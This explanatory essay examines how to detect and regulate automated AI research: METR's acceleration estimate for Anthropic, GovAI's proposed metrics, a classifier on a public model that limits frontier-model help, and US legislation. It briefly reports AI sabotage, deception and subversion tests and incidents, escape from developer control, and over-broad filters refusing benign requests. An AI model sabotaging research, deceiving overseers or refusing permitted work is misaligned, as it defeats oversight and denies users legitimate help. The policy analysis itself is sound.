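Companies publish one figure that bears on whether an AI did the work, the share of new code that AI generates. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Alphabet's statement to investors that AI generates half of the new code at Google. At Anthropic the share had passed 90 percent by November 2026. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August, according to a company figure in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. At OpenAI's research organization, agent workdays per human workday nearly doubled between mid-August and November, to 5.7.

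It is hard to tell from these numbers what the code is for. Google's half presumably includes code for maps, email and advertising as well as for Gemini. In 2022 Anthropic's engineers were doing AI research and wrote nearly all their code by hand, while a small firm that builds websites with Claude Code might now be above 90 percent. A high share therefore shows that a company uses AI coding tools, whether it builds websites or frontier models.

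The amount of code is no better as a marker, though it is some evidence of productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain. METR (2026) calculated in July that an eightfold rise would multiply total output by about 2.8, the square root of eight, if researchers used to spend half their time coding and if coding and other work contribute to research in a standard way. This assumes new lines of code are worth as much as old ones. The same calculation would apply to programmers at an insurance company, so a rise in code doesn't distinguish automated research from ordinary AI use.

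### One tool, two kinds of result

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that writes and selects algorithms (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), clearly did much of the work on its products, but they don't reveal its purpose. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and scores it. The system shows Gemini models some of the best programs so far, and the models propose changes. It then runs the changed programs, keeps the ones that score well and repeats the process. This works on any problem where a computer can score the answer.

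One problem came from Gemini's own training. Chips multiply large matrices (grids of numbers) by cutting them into tiles, and the choice of tiles affects how long the job takes. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the tiles, which made the multiplication routine 23 percent faster. That cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent, which implies that the routine had taken up only about a twentieth of it. The search took days, while engineers would have needed months. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so a Gemini model helped speed up Gemini's training.

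Novikov and colleagues also gave the system more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. Its best-known result is a way of multiplying two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. A scheduling rule it found for Google's data centers recovered 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity, which had been going to waste.

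An inspector who saw only these outputs would probably misjudge which ones were AI research. The matrix result looks the most like AI research, because much of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, but the paper reports no use of it in training Gemini. The tiling rule did speed up Gemini, but it looks like the tuning that engineers do for any heavy computing job. The scheduling rule frees capacity for both YouTube and Gemini, so nobody could say how much of it was AI research.

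Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues have since used the tool on 67 more mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Google began offering it to cloud customers in December 2025, so a delivery company can now use the system that sped up Gemini's training to plan its truck routes.

### Acceleration as the product

An inspector could instead look at the combined effect of all these outputs. If a company's models improve faster than its chips and staff can explain, something else must be helping. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough attempt so far to detect such a gap.

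According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff produced the estimate by holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared Anthropic's rate of progress on the index from March 2024 to October 2025 with its rate afterward. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's final estimate was a doubling, but it would not be surprised if the true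 ratio were 1.3 or 3.

The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

People outside Anthropic could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The faster trend becomes clear only when models that Anthropic had not released are included.

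#### How much of it is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if progress has sped up from a rate of 1 to 2, AI contributes 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without it would be about 1.2. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

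The 80 percent matters more to a rule than the doubling does, because progress can accelerate for reasons unrelated to automated research. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that several measures of AI capability had accelerated around the time in 2024 when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new training technique seems to have been enough to cause this. Epoch AI also warned that the speedup might not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. METR's estimate has the same limitation, since it covers well-specified tasks. Anthropic's models are also close to the top score on a growing number of the benchmarks.

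The evidence for AI's share is not public. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing it. Bot Mutiny lists other things METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

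METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The reason is fair, but it points to a lasting problem for any inspector, because the best evidence that a company has sped up its research is a detailed account of what sped it up, which a rival would also want. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose future access to companies by criticizing redactions.

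#### When 1.97 is not 2

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress, so small differences near two matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

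METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 and the threshold is two, so nobody can say whether the company had crossed it. A legal threshold set at the same point would invite the same dispute.

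### What a fourfold gain would mean

Another possible sign is how much more productive researchers become. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document on abilities and risks that accompanied the model, cited a survey in which employees estimated the gain at about fourfold. The company also estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, disputes both the fourfold figure and the estimate of how productivity gains translate into overall progress.

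Part of the trouble is that "four times as productive" can mean at least four things:

- Anthropic would do equally well if it gave up AI and all its employees did everything, meetings included, four times faster.
- Anthropic would do equally well if it gave up AI and had four times as many employees.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.
- AI did most of the work, perhaps three quarters of it.

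The first would be an enormous change, and the third might not be. An engineer might have Claude build a dashboard in ten minutes that would take a day to build by hand, but without Claude the engineer probably wouldn't have built it. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked, partly because of cases like this.

Redwood uses the first meaning, which it calls serial labor acceleration, and calculates the effect of a fourfold gain. It assumes that research speed grows with labor to the power 0.55 and with computing for experiments to the power 0.45. If labor speeds up fourfold and computing stays the same, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Redwood also assumes that better methods supply two thirds of AI progress and bigger training runs supply the rest, so overall progress would be 2/3 × 2.15 +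 1/3, or about 1.75, times the old rate.

By the same formula, progress would double at a labor gain of about 5.3. Redwood thinks a model from the AI Futures Project would give a figure of around 8. Anthropic's statement implies a figure of about 40, which Redwood finds very hard to believe if the company means the same kind of gain. The exponents are guesses. Redwood considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labor. Across that range, a fourfold labor gain would multiply progress by 1.3 to 2.1.

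Redwood guessed that the gain from Mythos was only about 1.55, which by its formula makes progress about 1.2 times as fast. It suspected that the survey mostly captured an impression, so the factor of 40 could accurately describe the survey's numbers but have no other use. METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier Anthropic survey, citing its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

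Both sides now have to account for METR's autumn assessment. If AI has raised the rate of progress from 1.2 to 2, as above, that is an increase by a factor of about 1.67, which corresponds to a labor gain of about 3.5 under Redwood's formula. Cotra's estimate is higher, at 4 to 9 for the start of the acceleration and perhaps 10 by November. Her calculation allows for easy discoveries running out, so that researchers need ever more help to keep up the faster pace. By then, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a gain of about 12.

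Redwood's low estimates of the gain therefore look wrong for the later models. Mowshowitz reports that Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. But Redwood's objection to the conversion looks right, because progress roughly doubled when staff reported 12, far short of 40.

None of this would help an inspector much. People infer the productivity gain from surveys and formulas, and programmers at a bank that gives them the same agents might also report a fourfold gain in a survey.

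### Fourteen measurements

Alan Chan, of the AI governance research organization GovAI, and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for tracking automated AI research and its effects on AI progress and human oversight. Some could help decide what a rule covers, though they were not designed for that. The last column below gives an assessment of whether each metric could serve as a marker, identifying automated research before or while it happens, or only shows an effect afterwards.

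| Metric | What it records | Use to a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI research tests | How well a model does tasks such as replicating a paper | Early warning about a model, whoever uses it |
| 2. Comparison trials | How AI alone, people alone and mixed teams do on the same tasks | The same, at greater cost |
| 3. Planted sabotage | How often the company's checks catch an AI told to sabotage research | Tests the safeguards |
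| 4. Misalignment tests | How often a model cheats or deceives in a test | Describes the model |
| 5. Computing efficiency | The yearly fall in computing needed to reach a given score | Effect |
| 6. Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of what AI adds | Effect |
| 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Possible marker |
| 8. Researchers' time | Hours spent on coding, on experiments and on directing AI | Effect |
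| 9. Defects | Faults in AI-made work, and when someone found them | Effect |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | Effect |
| 11. Headcount | The number, seniority and performance of researchers | Effect, probably slow |
| 12. Use of computing | How computing divides among training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Possible marker |
| 13. Capital share | Computing as a percentage of research spending | Effect |
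| 14. Permission lists | What agents may do, and with how much human approval | Possible marker |

Several of the effects of automated research can also have other causes. Suppose a developer spends $8 billion a year on computing for research and $2 billion on everything else, mainly staff, so its capital share is 80 percent. If the price of chips doubles and nothing else changes, the share rises to 89 percent, as if AI had replaced people. A growing headcount doesn't rule out automation, either. Until AI can do everything, each remaining person may become more valuable, so a company might hire more researchers as it automates.

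The tests come early enough to be useful, but they describe a model that anyone may be able to buy. They also become less informative as models reach the top scores. Claude Opus 4.6 had already done so on all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, according to Chan and colleagues, and Kinniment and colleagues report the same problem with research-related tests. Comparison trials can miss relevant tasks. When METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers, the study was missing tasks where AI should help most, because developers who expect a large gain are less willing to work without it. METR concluded that its result was probably a lower bound.

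The three possible markers concern how a company organizes its research. Chan and colleagues suggest adding the questions about AI's role in big decisions to existing approval forms, such as the sign-off for a training run. The answers would exist before the run starts, but they would be subjective, and researchers might play down how much they relied on AI. To track computing use, one classifier could label the jobs on a cluster and another could label conversations with internal agents. If internal agents' share of computing rose relative to customers', that would suggest more automation. Comparing the two helps rule out company growth as the explanation.

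Permission lists are the earliest of the three, because a company has to decide what an agent may do before the agent does it. If agents may start a large training run without human review, the list shows this even if no agent has ever done so. The list can differ from practice, since managers may grant exceptions freely or approve everything without reading it.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider confidential reporting on high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, computing use, and capital share, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets, but an enforcer can't use an industry-wide total to apply a rule to one company. They also concede that many of the metrics lag behind events, that companies collect most of the data themselves, and that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention.

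Another problem they warn about is harder to fix by collecting better data. AI could do nearly every research task while progress is still limited by one that only people can do, such as choosing a direction. Automating that last task could speed progress up dramatically but barely change the measurements. Only the record of high-stakes decisions directly covers that task.

All three markers also depend on someone already knowing which companies do AI research. The bank has a computing bill and approval forms too, and its permission list might let an agent retrain and replace the fraud detector every night without human review. The same permission would be alarming for a frontier developer's main model.

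## Whether a filter can pick it out of live use

Permission lists and computing records help an inspector who already knows which companies to visit. A company that sells an AI model to the public has a harder problem, because it mostly doesn't know what its customers are building. In June 2026, Anthropic tried to solve this problem by giving Claude Fable 5 a classifier, a program that reads requests and sorts them by topic, to spot those aimed at developing frontier models and limit the model's help with them.

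### What the filter covered

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes one model with two sets of safeguards. Vetted partners could use Mythos 5, and everyone else got Fable 5, which had filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (attempts to copy the model's abilities), and frontier LLM development. Section 1.5 gives three examples of frontier LLM development: building pretraining pipelines, building infrastructure that spreads training across many chips, and designing chips for machine learning. Anthropic expected this last filter not to affect the vast majority of AI research.

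This version of the line depends on subject matter. An engineer who asks one question about a training cluster is in scope, and so is an agent that runs the cluster for a week. An agent that chooses its own experiments on a single chip is probably out of scope, no matter how little supervision it has.

Anthropic gave two reasons for filtering. First, it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", although it was unsure how severe this risk was. Second, its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but such a ban mostly restrains people who intend to follow it. A filter would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

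These reasons don't single out the same customers. A rival with excellent safeguards breaks the terms but gives little cause for concern about safety, while a government laboratory that trains a powerful model for its own use, with no safeguards, may not compete with Anthropic. The filter can examine only the traffic, not whether the customer is a competitor or has safeguards. Anthropic's documentation for programmers now explains the restriction in terms of competition. *Refusals and fallback* describes the category as requests that could help with "the development of competing AI models", and says that benign machine-learning work can also trigger it.

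The ban is much broader than the filter. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid using Claude to develop competing products, a category that includes developing or training any machine-learning model. Read literally, this covers a student who trains a spam classifier. Such a broad clause is workable because the company chooses when to enforce it. A filter runs on every request, so Anthropic had to aim it at something narrower.

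In the same card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff, and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the company's progress. The restriction therefore concerned AI-assisted engineering at other companies, the part of AI research that most resembles ordinary programming, rather than research a model could do by itself.

### A filter that users couldn't see

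For cybersecurity, biology and distillation, Fable 5 openly handed flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards for frontier development were originally invisible to users, as Anthropic explained in the card's first edition, whose wording Willison (2026) preserved. Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. Anthropic might alter the prompt, apply steering vectors (which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction) or fine-tune a small part of the model. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

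Anthropic's early prototypes for making a model worse at one thing caused repeated reasoning failures and what the company calls apparent distress in the model. The version it launched did not raise the company's measures of distress.

Anthropic explained why it hid the filter in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. It said that users can probe a visible filter, so a visible one would have to be robust, which takes time. A hidden filter could have a narrower target, so Anthropic could launch it sooner and with very few false positives. This trade-off is plausible, because a person who sees every refusal can learn roughly where the filter's edge lies. The company then has to block a margin around the work it wants to stop, and much of the work in that margin is legitimate.

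Secrecy also makes the filter's mistakes harder to correct. mkotlikov points out in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that a user can work around a mistaken refusal, but nobody can notice a mistaken hidden intervention. Anthropic would therefore have lost user reports of these errors, a good source of corrections. Secrecy also casts doubt on answers the filter never touched, because a researcher who gets a mediocre answer can't tell whether the question was hard or the company had weakened the model.

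Fable 5 came out on June 9, and objections began within hours. Goldman (2026) collected many of them in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert called the loss of access "appalling" and the company "anti-science". Dean Ball wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype used to justify monopolistic behavior. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, thought concentrating these capabilities would slow scientific progress. Jeremy Howard wanted to restrict the leading company's own use instead.

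Anthropic gave in late Wednesday, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, as they did for the other filters. Anthropic apologized for "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* points out that Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Willison would have preferred the company to drop the category entirely, and called its justification "pretty science-fiction".

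Others defended the aim. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a commentary posted on the LessWrong forum, holds that Anthropic has "fully legitimate reasons" to keep others from developing frontier models with Fable, even if the motive is partly competitive. It treats the secrecy as a serious mistake that Anthropic fixed within 48 hours. Lambert, in Interconnects, found the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology frustrating but intellectually consistent. Much of the anger was therefore about concealment. Ending the concealment did not make frontier development easier to recognize, and by Anthropic's own reasoning it made the filter less precise.

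### Who the filter caught, and who stayed away

There is little evidence about whom the filter caught. The best candidate for a false positive is the user who was switched to Opus 4.8 over the mathematics in a published paper. But nobody has confirmed this, and Anthropic's apps tell users which model answered, so the user may have had to guess which filter was responsible. The user said that the work was still good and that they knew about the switch only from the notice, so many people would probably not have noticed it under the hidden version.

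A clearer mistake came from the biology filter. The writer at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got a downgrade, though the same question worked normally soon afterwards. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". The error and his comment show that Anthropic had tuned the launch filters cautiously, but they aren't evidence about the frontier-development filter in particular.

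The other complaints were mostly fears. In posts, Neyshabur imagined Fable 5 turning away people who work on AI for cancer and Alzheimer's disease, but didn't report any refusals. Critics worried that academics could no longer benchmark the model reliably. The safety researchers who were unsure whether the limits covered them, some of whom work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside models), had no refusals to report either. Nobody could have confirmed these fears while the filter was hidden, so the lack of confirmed cases from those two days doesn't suggest that the filter was accurate.

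Some safety researchers became reluctant to use Fable 5 at all. Anthropic's estimate of affected traffic, 0.03 percent, leaves out the requests they didn't send, as any such estimate would. A vague rule probably keeps more people away than a clear one.

### What a share of traffic can't show

The estimate also leaves out what share of the filter's flags were correct. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model receives a million requests, of which 100 are true attempts to develop a frontier model. If the filter catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of the rest, it produces 90 correct flags and about 500 false ones, so only about 15 percent of its flags are correct. False flags outnumber correct ones because the 0.05 percent applies to 999,900 requests and the 90 percent to only 100.

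This filter flags 0.059 percent of traffic. Very different filters would flag exactly the same share:

| Invented case | True targets in a million requests | Share of targets caught | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly wrong | 100 | 90% | 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| Mostly right | 600 | 90% | 0.005% | 540 | 50 | 92% |
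| Always wrong | 0 | none to catch | 0.059% | 0 | 590 | 0% |

A flag rate of 0.059 percent isn't enough to tell which row describes the filter, and Anthropic's 0.03 percent has the same limitation. Anthropic's figure does limit the possible harm to ordinary users, because a filter that affects 300 requests in a million can't wrongly affect more than 300. But it gives rule-writers almost no information about whether the filter can recognize frontier development.

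If a filter caught 90 of 100 true targets in a million requests, its false positive rate would have to be below about one in 11,000 for most of its flags to be right, and about one in 100,000 for nine in ten to be right. If loosening the filter to catch 99 targets raised the false positive rate from about 0.05 to 0.2 percent, the company would wrongly flag about 1,500 more requests to catch nine more targets.

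Agents make the problem worse because one task can involve hundreds of requests. If each request in an ordinary session carried an independent 0.05 percent risk, a session of 200 requests would have about a one in ten chance of a false flag. In practice the errors would not be independent, because someone training a small language model might trigger the filter repeatedly, while someone repairing a website would almost never trigger it. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged conversation stays on the Opus model until the user switches back.

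The overall averages don't show this kind of clustering. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, reports that all the safeguards together trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions. But on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of 89 command-line tasks, a safety refusal interrupted 20.9 percent of Fable 5's trials. Most of those refusals presumably came from the cybersecurity filter, since the tasks involve working directly on computer systems. Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent, compared with 88 percent for the same model without the filters.

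### Looking at customers instead of requests

Anthropic's other figure is more informative: the effect would fall mostly on fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. Random errors would be spread across all customers, so the concentration suggests that the filter was detecting a particular kind of work. If those organizations sent only their proportional share of traffic, the filter would have affected about three in ten of their requests. They probably sent more, so the true proportion was likely lower.

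Concentration also suggests that adding up each customer's flags would work better than judging requests one at a time. Suppose again that the false positive rate is 0.05 percent. An insurance company that sends 10,000 requests would get about five flags. A developer that sends the same number, 200 of them about frontier training, would get about 185 if the filter caught 90 percent of those. The filter could easily separate these two customers even if most of its flags overall were wrong, and a person could then look into the second one. Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, so it could in principle count flags this way.

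Adding up flags removes random errors, but it doesn't help with customers whose work looks like frontier development. A university group that trains modest language models on a shared cluster might also get 185 flags. Someone would have to find out how large its models were and what it planned to do with them. A developer trying to avoid notice could also split its work among several accounts.

Anthropic's filter does get the extra context of a long agent session, because it checks everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory from earlier conversations. But the model may read about frontier development when the user isn't doing any. The user who was checking a published paper had given the model the paper's mathematics, and a journalist or student could do the same.

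mkotlikov describes a pretraining pipeline as a data loader plus a plan for dividing the data, and argues that such code carries no label of scale for a classifier to read. This is less convincing for a long session, in which the number of chips often comes up, but customers who know that they are breaking the terms have the most reason to share only single files.

### What counts as a mistake

Anthropic has published some information about the filter's accuracy, but no rates. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists biology, distillation and frontier development as the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. Its developer documentation reports "low volumes of false positives" for the same three. A low volume isn't the same as a low rate, and neither means that most flags are right. In the invented example, the filter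 made only 500 mistakes in a million requests, but five out of six flags were wrong.

The comparison with biology shows that even a broad filter can count as having few false positives if the company intends it to block a great deal. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and expected many false positives in the near term. It narrowed the biology filter in August, but the help page still advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research.

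Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 defines false positives, in its discussion of cybersecurity, as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". By that definition, an academic's request for help with distributed training may not be a false positive, because the filter targets distributed training infrastructure. But the academic is no threat under either of Anthropic's reasons, so a rule-writer would count the block as over-inclusion. A company could therefore report a low false positive rate even if most of the people its filter stopped were harmless.

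Mistakes also cost customers money. Anthropic charges for refusals in these three categories even if the model has written nothing, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around the filters. Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens, so a refused request with 100,000 tokens of code would cost $1, before any discount for text the system had recently processed. If the customer has chosen automatic fallback, the second model's answer costs extra. The charge for one refusal is small, but an agent could run into many refusals.

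Outsiders could estimate how often the filter's flags are right, without seeing how it works, by reading a random sample of 100 flagged requests. If 15 percent of all flags were right, the sample estimate would probably be within about seven percentage points of that. The reviewers would need to know something about each customer, because a request alone often doesn't reveal its purpose.

Random sampling works badly for finding what the filter missed. In the invented example, the filter missed ten requests in a million, so reviewers would have to read about 100,000 unflagged requests to find one. They would do better to start with known cases, which Anthropic has plenty of because its own engineers use Claude to build Claude. Anthropic could run the filter on a sample of those engineers' sessions and on sessions from ordinary customers, and publish both results. This would be a version of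 the blind sorting test, though it would overstate how much the filter catches when customers try to hide what they are doing.

### The restriction after June

In the revised card of June 11, Anthropic removed the 0.03 percent estimate and the description of the hidden safeguards. The estimate was for a filter that no longer existed. Anthropic did not replace it with an estimate for the visible filter, which it had expected to make more mistakes.

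The Fable 5.1 card, published on September 1, has no section on the restriction. Its summary and introduction mention additional safeguards only for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. But the help page lists "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks" among the requests that Fable 5 and 5.1 may hand to another model, so the filter was still in use. The page's examples are distributed training infrastructure, chip design, and kernels for certain non-standard chips. They no longer include pretraining pipelines. Anthropic may have narrowed the filter, which would partly answer mkotlikov's objection, or it may just have chosen different examples.

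Companies that want to run models on unusual hardware need such kernels whether or not they train their own models, as Anthropic did for its move to AMD chips. This part of the filter seems especially likely to catch companies that only want to serve someone else's model more cheaply.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the next version, names safeguards for cybersecurity and biology but doesn't mention frontier development, so a customer can't tell from it whether the filter still applies. Anthropic does advertise the model there for machine-learning research, describing it as well suited to loops in which it measures results, tests changes and raises scores "without much pushing".

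So a customer who wants an agent to run its own machine-learning experiments is welcome, while one who wants help connecting thousands of chips may get an older model. That makes sense if the aim is to avoid helping companies that train very large models, since few others need such infrastructure. It makes much less sense as protection against AI research that slips out of human control, because control matters most in choosing and interpreting experiments. A filter that tried to stop agents from doing that work would also catch a bank whose agent improves its fraud detector every night.

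Even a perfect filter could withhold only the restricted model's advantage over the best alternative. In June that advantage was fairly large. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, Fable 5 solved 80 percent, Opus 4.8 solved 69.2 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 58.6 percent. A rival's engineer whose request was caught by the filter got Opus 4.8, a weaker assistant that still did better on this test than OpenAI's model.

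The difference has since shrunk on some tests. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, Fable 5.2 scores 49.1 percent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.8 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1 percent. A company that Anthropic turned away could switch to one of these other models and lose relatively little, unless OpenAI and Google applied a similar filter. Understanding AI judged in June that Fable 5's safety filters as a whole were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. A restriction by one seller mainly changes where customers buy AI help, so it probably slows them down much less than its designers intend.

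### Trusted access

Anthropic usually handles false positives in sensitive fields by vetting people. Security teams can apply to its Cyber Verification Program, and biologists to its Life Sciences Verification Program. Those who qualify get looser safeguards, in some cases through the Mythos version of a model. The Fable 5.2 page lists these two programs but none for AI researchers.

A program for AI researchers could greatly increase the share of flags that are correct. Suppose 400 of the 500 false flags in the invented example came from university groups and safety organizations that Anthropic could identify. If it exempted them, the filter would raise 190 flags instead of 590, and 47 percent of them would be correct, up from 15 percent. The improvement would come entirely from knowing who the customers were, as with a rule based on the developer's identity, and the filter would be no better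 at recognizing frontier development.

Vetting would be harder here than in biology. A verification program for biologists can check whether a laboratory is legitimate, because most of the people it is meant to keep out don't run legitimate laboratories. Anthropic's terms exclude competitors, who are legitimate AI researchers almost by definition. Google DeepMind's safety team, for example, would easily pass such a check. If it wanted help training a model on safer data, Anthropic's worry about poorly protected systems would be a reason to help, but its ban on competing models would be a reason to refuse.

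Open-model developers such as Lambert would be the most difficult applicants. They publish their methods, and many academic researchers depend on models they can download and modify. But anyone can download those models, including a developer with no safeguards, and an open model can compete with Claude for some customers. Anthropic could limit the size of the models that approved researchers may train, which would admit most university groups but exclude developers who want open models to keep up with the frontier.

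## Whether a law can define it

Anthropic chooses which researchers to trust, and it changed its filter within two days of the complaints in June. Lawmakers have less room for error, because their definitions bind people who never agreed to any terms of service, and courts may have to apply them to tools that don't exist yet. Under some current proposals, a violation could lead to prison.

American legislators also use capability as a marker, which none of the four views does. Capability here means what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The table shows the marker and the consequence in each of the main laws and proposals.

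| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Marker | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developer, identified by training compute and revenue | Reporting, with civil penalties |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Introduced in the House in August | Developer, plus the model's capability and AI's part in building it | Measurement, and disclosure on request |
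| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September | Capability, plus training compute for a temporary pause | Prohibition, then licensing |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Announced in September, with a summary | Activity, plus developer | Prohibition until an agency approves, and licensing |
| Casar's narrower ban | An idea for the next Congress | None chosen yet | Prohibition |
| California's November recommendations | Advice to lawmakers | Activity and autonomy | A power to impose caps, plus testing and incident reports |

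Federal bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, so the wording could change soon.

### Laws that name the developer

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, does not define AI research. It applies instead to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so one chip at full speed would need more than 3,000 years to reach the threshold, and 10,000 chips would need about four months. A bank training a fraud detector would not cross the threshold by accident.

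A California act requires the largest developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their own frontier models internally and to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the Legislature's summary, the act exempts these reports from public records requests and sets civil penalties, which the Attorney General enforces. The exemption helps protect trade secrets.

Agents that choose a developer's training experiments are a clear case of internal use. But SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by mass casualties or very large damage from a few causes, such as help with weapons, an unsupervised cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. Doubling the pace of research doesn't by itself meet that definition. A company could hand all its research to agents and would have to tell the state only if its own staff thought this made one of the listed disasters more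 likely. The act therefore covers the right companies but doesn't require them to report how much of their research AI does.

Other lawmakers have started with the developer. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups California's law with those of New York and Illinois, which also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. In Congress, Rep. Obernolte's office has published a summary of a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The summary's list of terms to be defined includes "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not automated AI research or recursive self-improvement.

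California may soon extend its rules to more companies and to model development through the Assure Act, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026). The auditors the bill would place inside companies could see who decides which experiment to run next.

### Measuring without restricting

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) comes closest to a measurement of automated AI research. Its sponsors are George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican. It builds on the agreements under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests frontier models before release. NIST's director could sign such an agreement only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, how far AI had helped to build the model. The bill gives three examples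 of what the director could ask for:

- any measure of AI's part in the work that the company already keeps in the ordinary course of business;
- an estimate of how much of that work AI did "without human review";
- the method behind the estimate.

The tests themselves would also have to cover the model's ability to "autonomously facilitate or conduct" AI research.

These provisions differ widely in what they cover. The general disclosure covers any AI use that helped the research, which is close to the CSET workshop's definition and would include most of a frontier developer's research. The estimate of unreviewed work covers much less, but it depends on what the company counts as review. If an engineer approves 2,000 lines after reading 50, one company might count all 2,000 as reviewed and another might count only 50.

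The phrase "autonomously facilitate" is also very loose. An agent that repairs a data loader on its own facilitates AI research if the loader feeds a language model, so almost any good coding agent has this capability. This looseness does little harm in a test, where the worst result is an uninformative paragraph in an evaluation.

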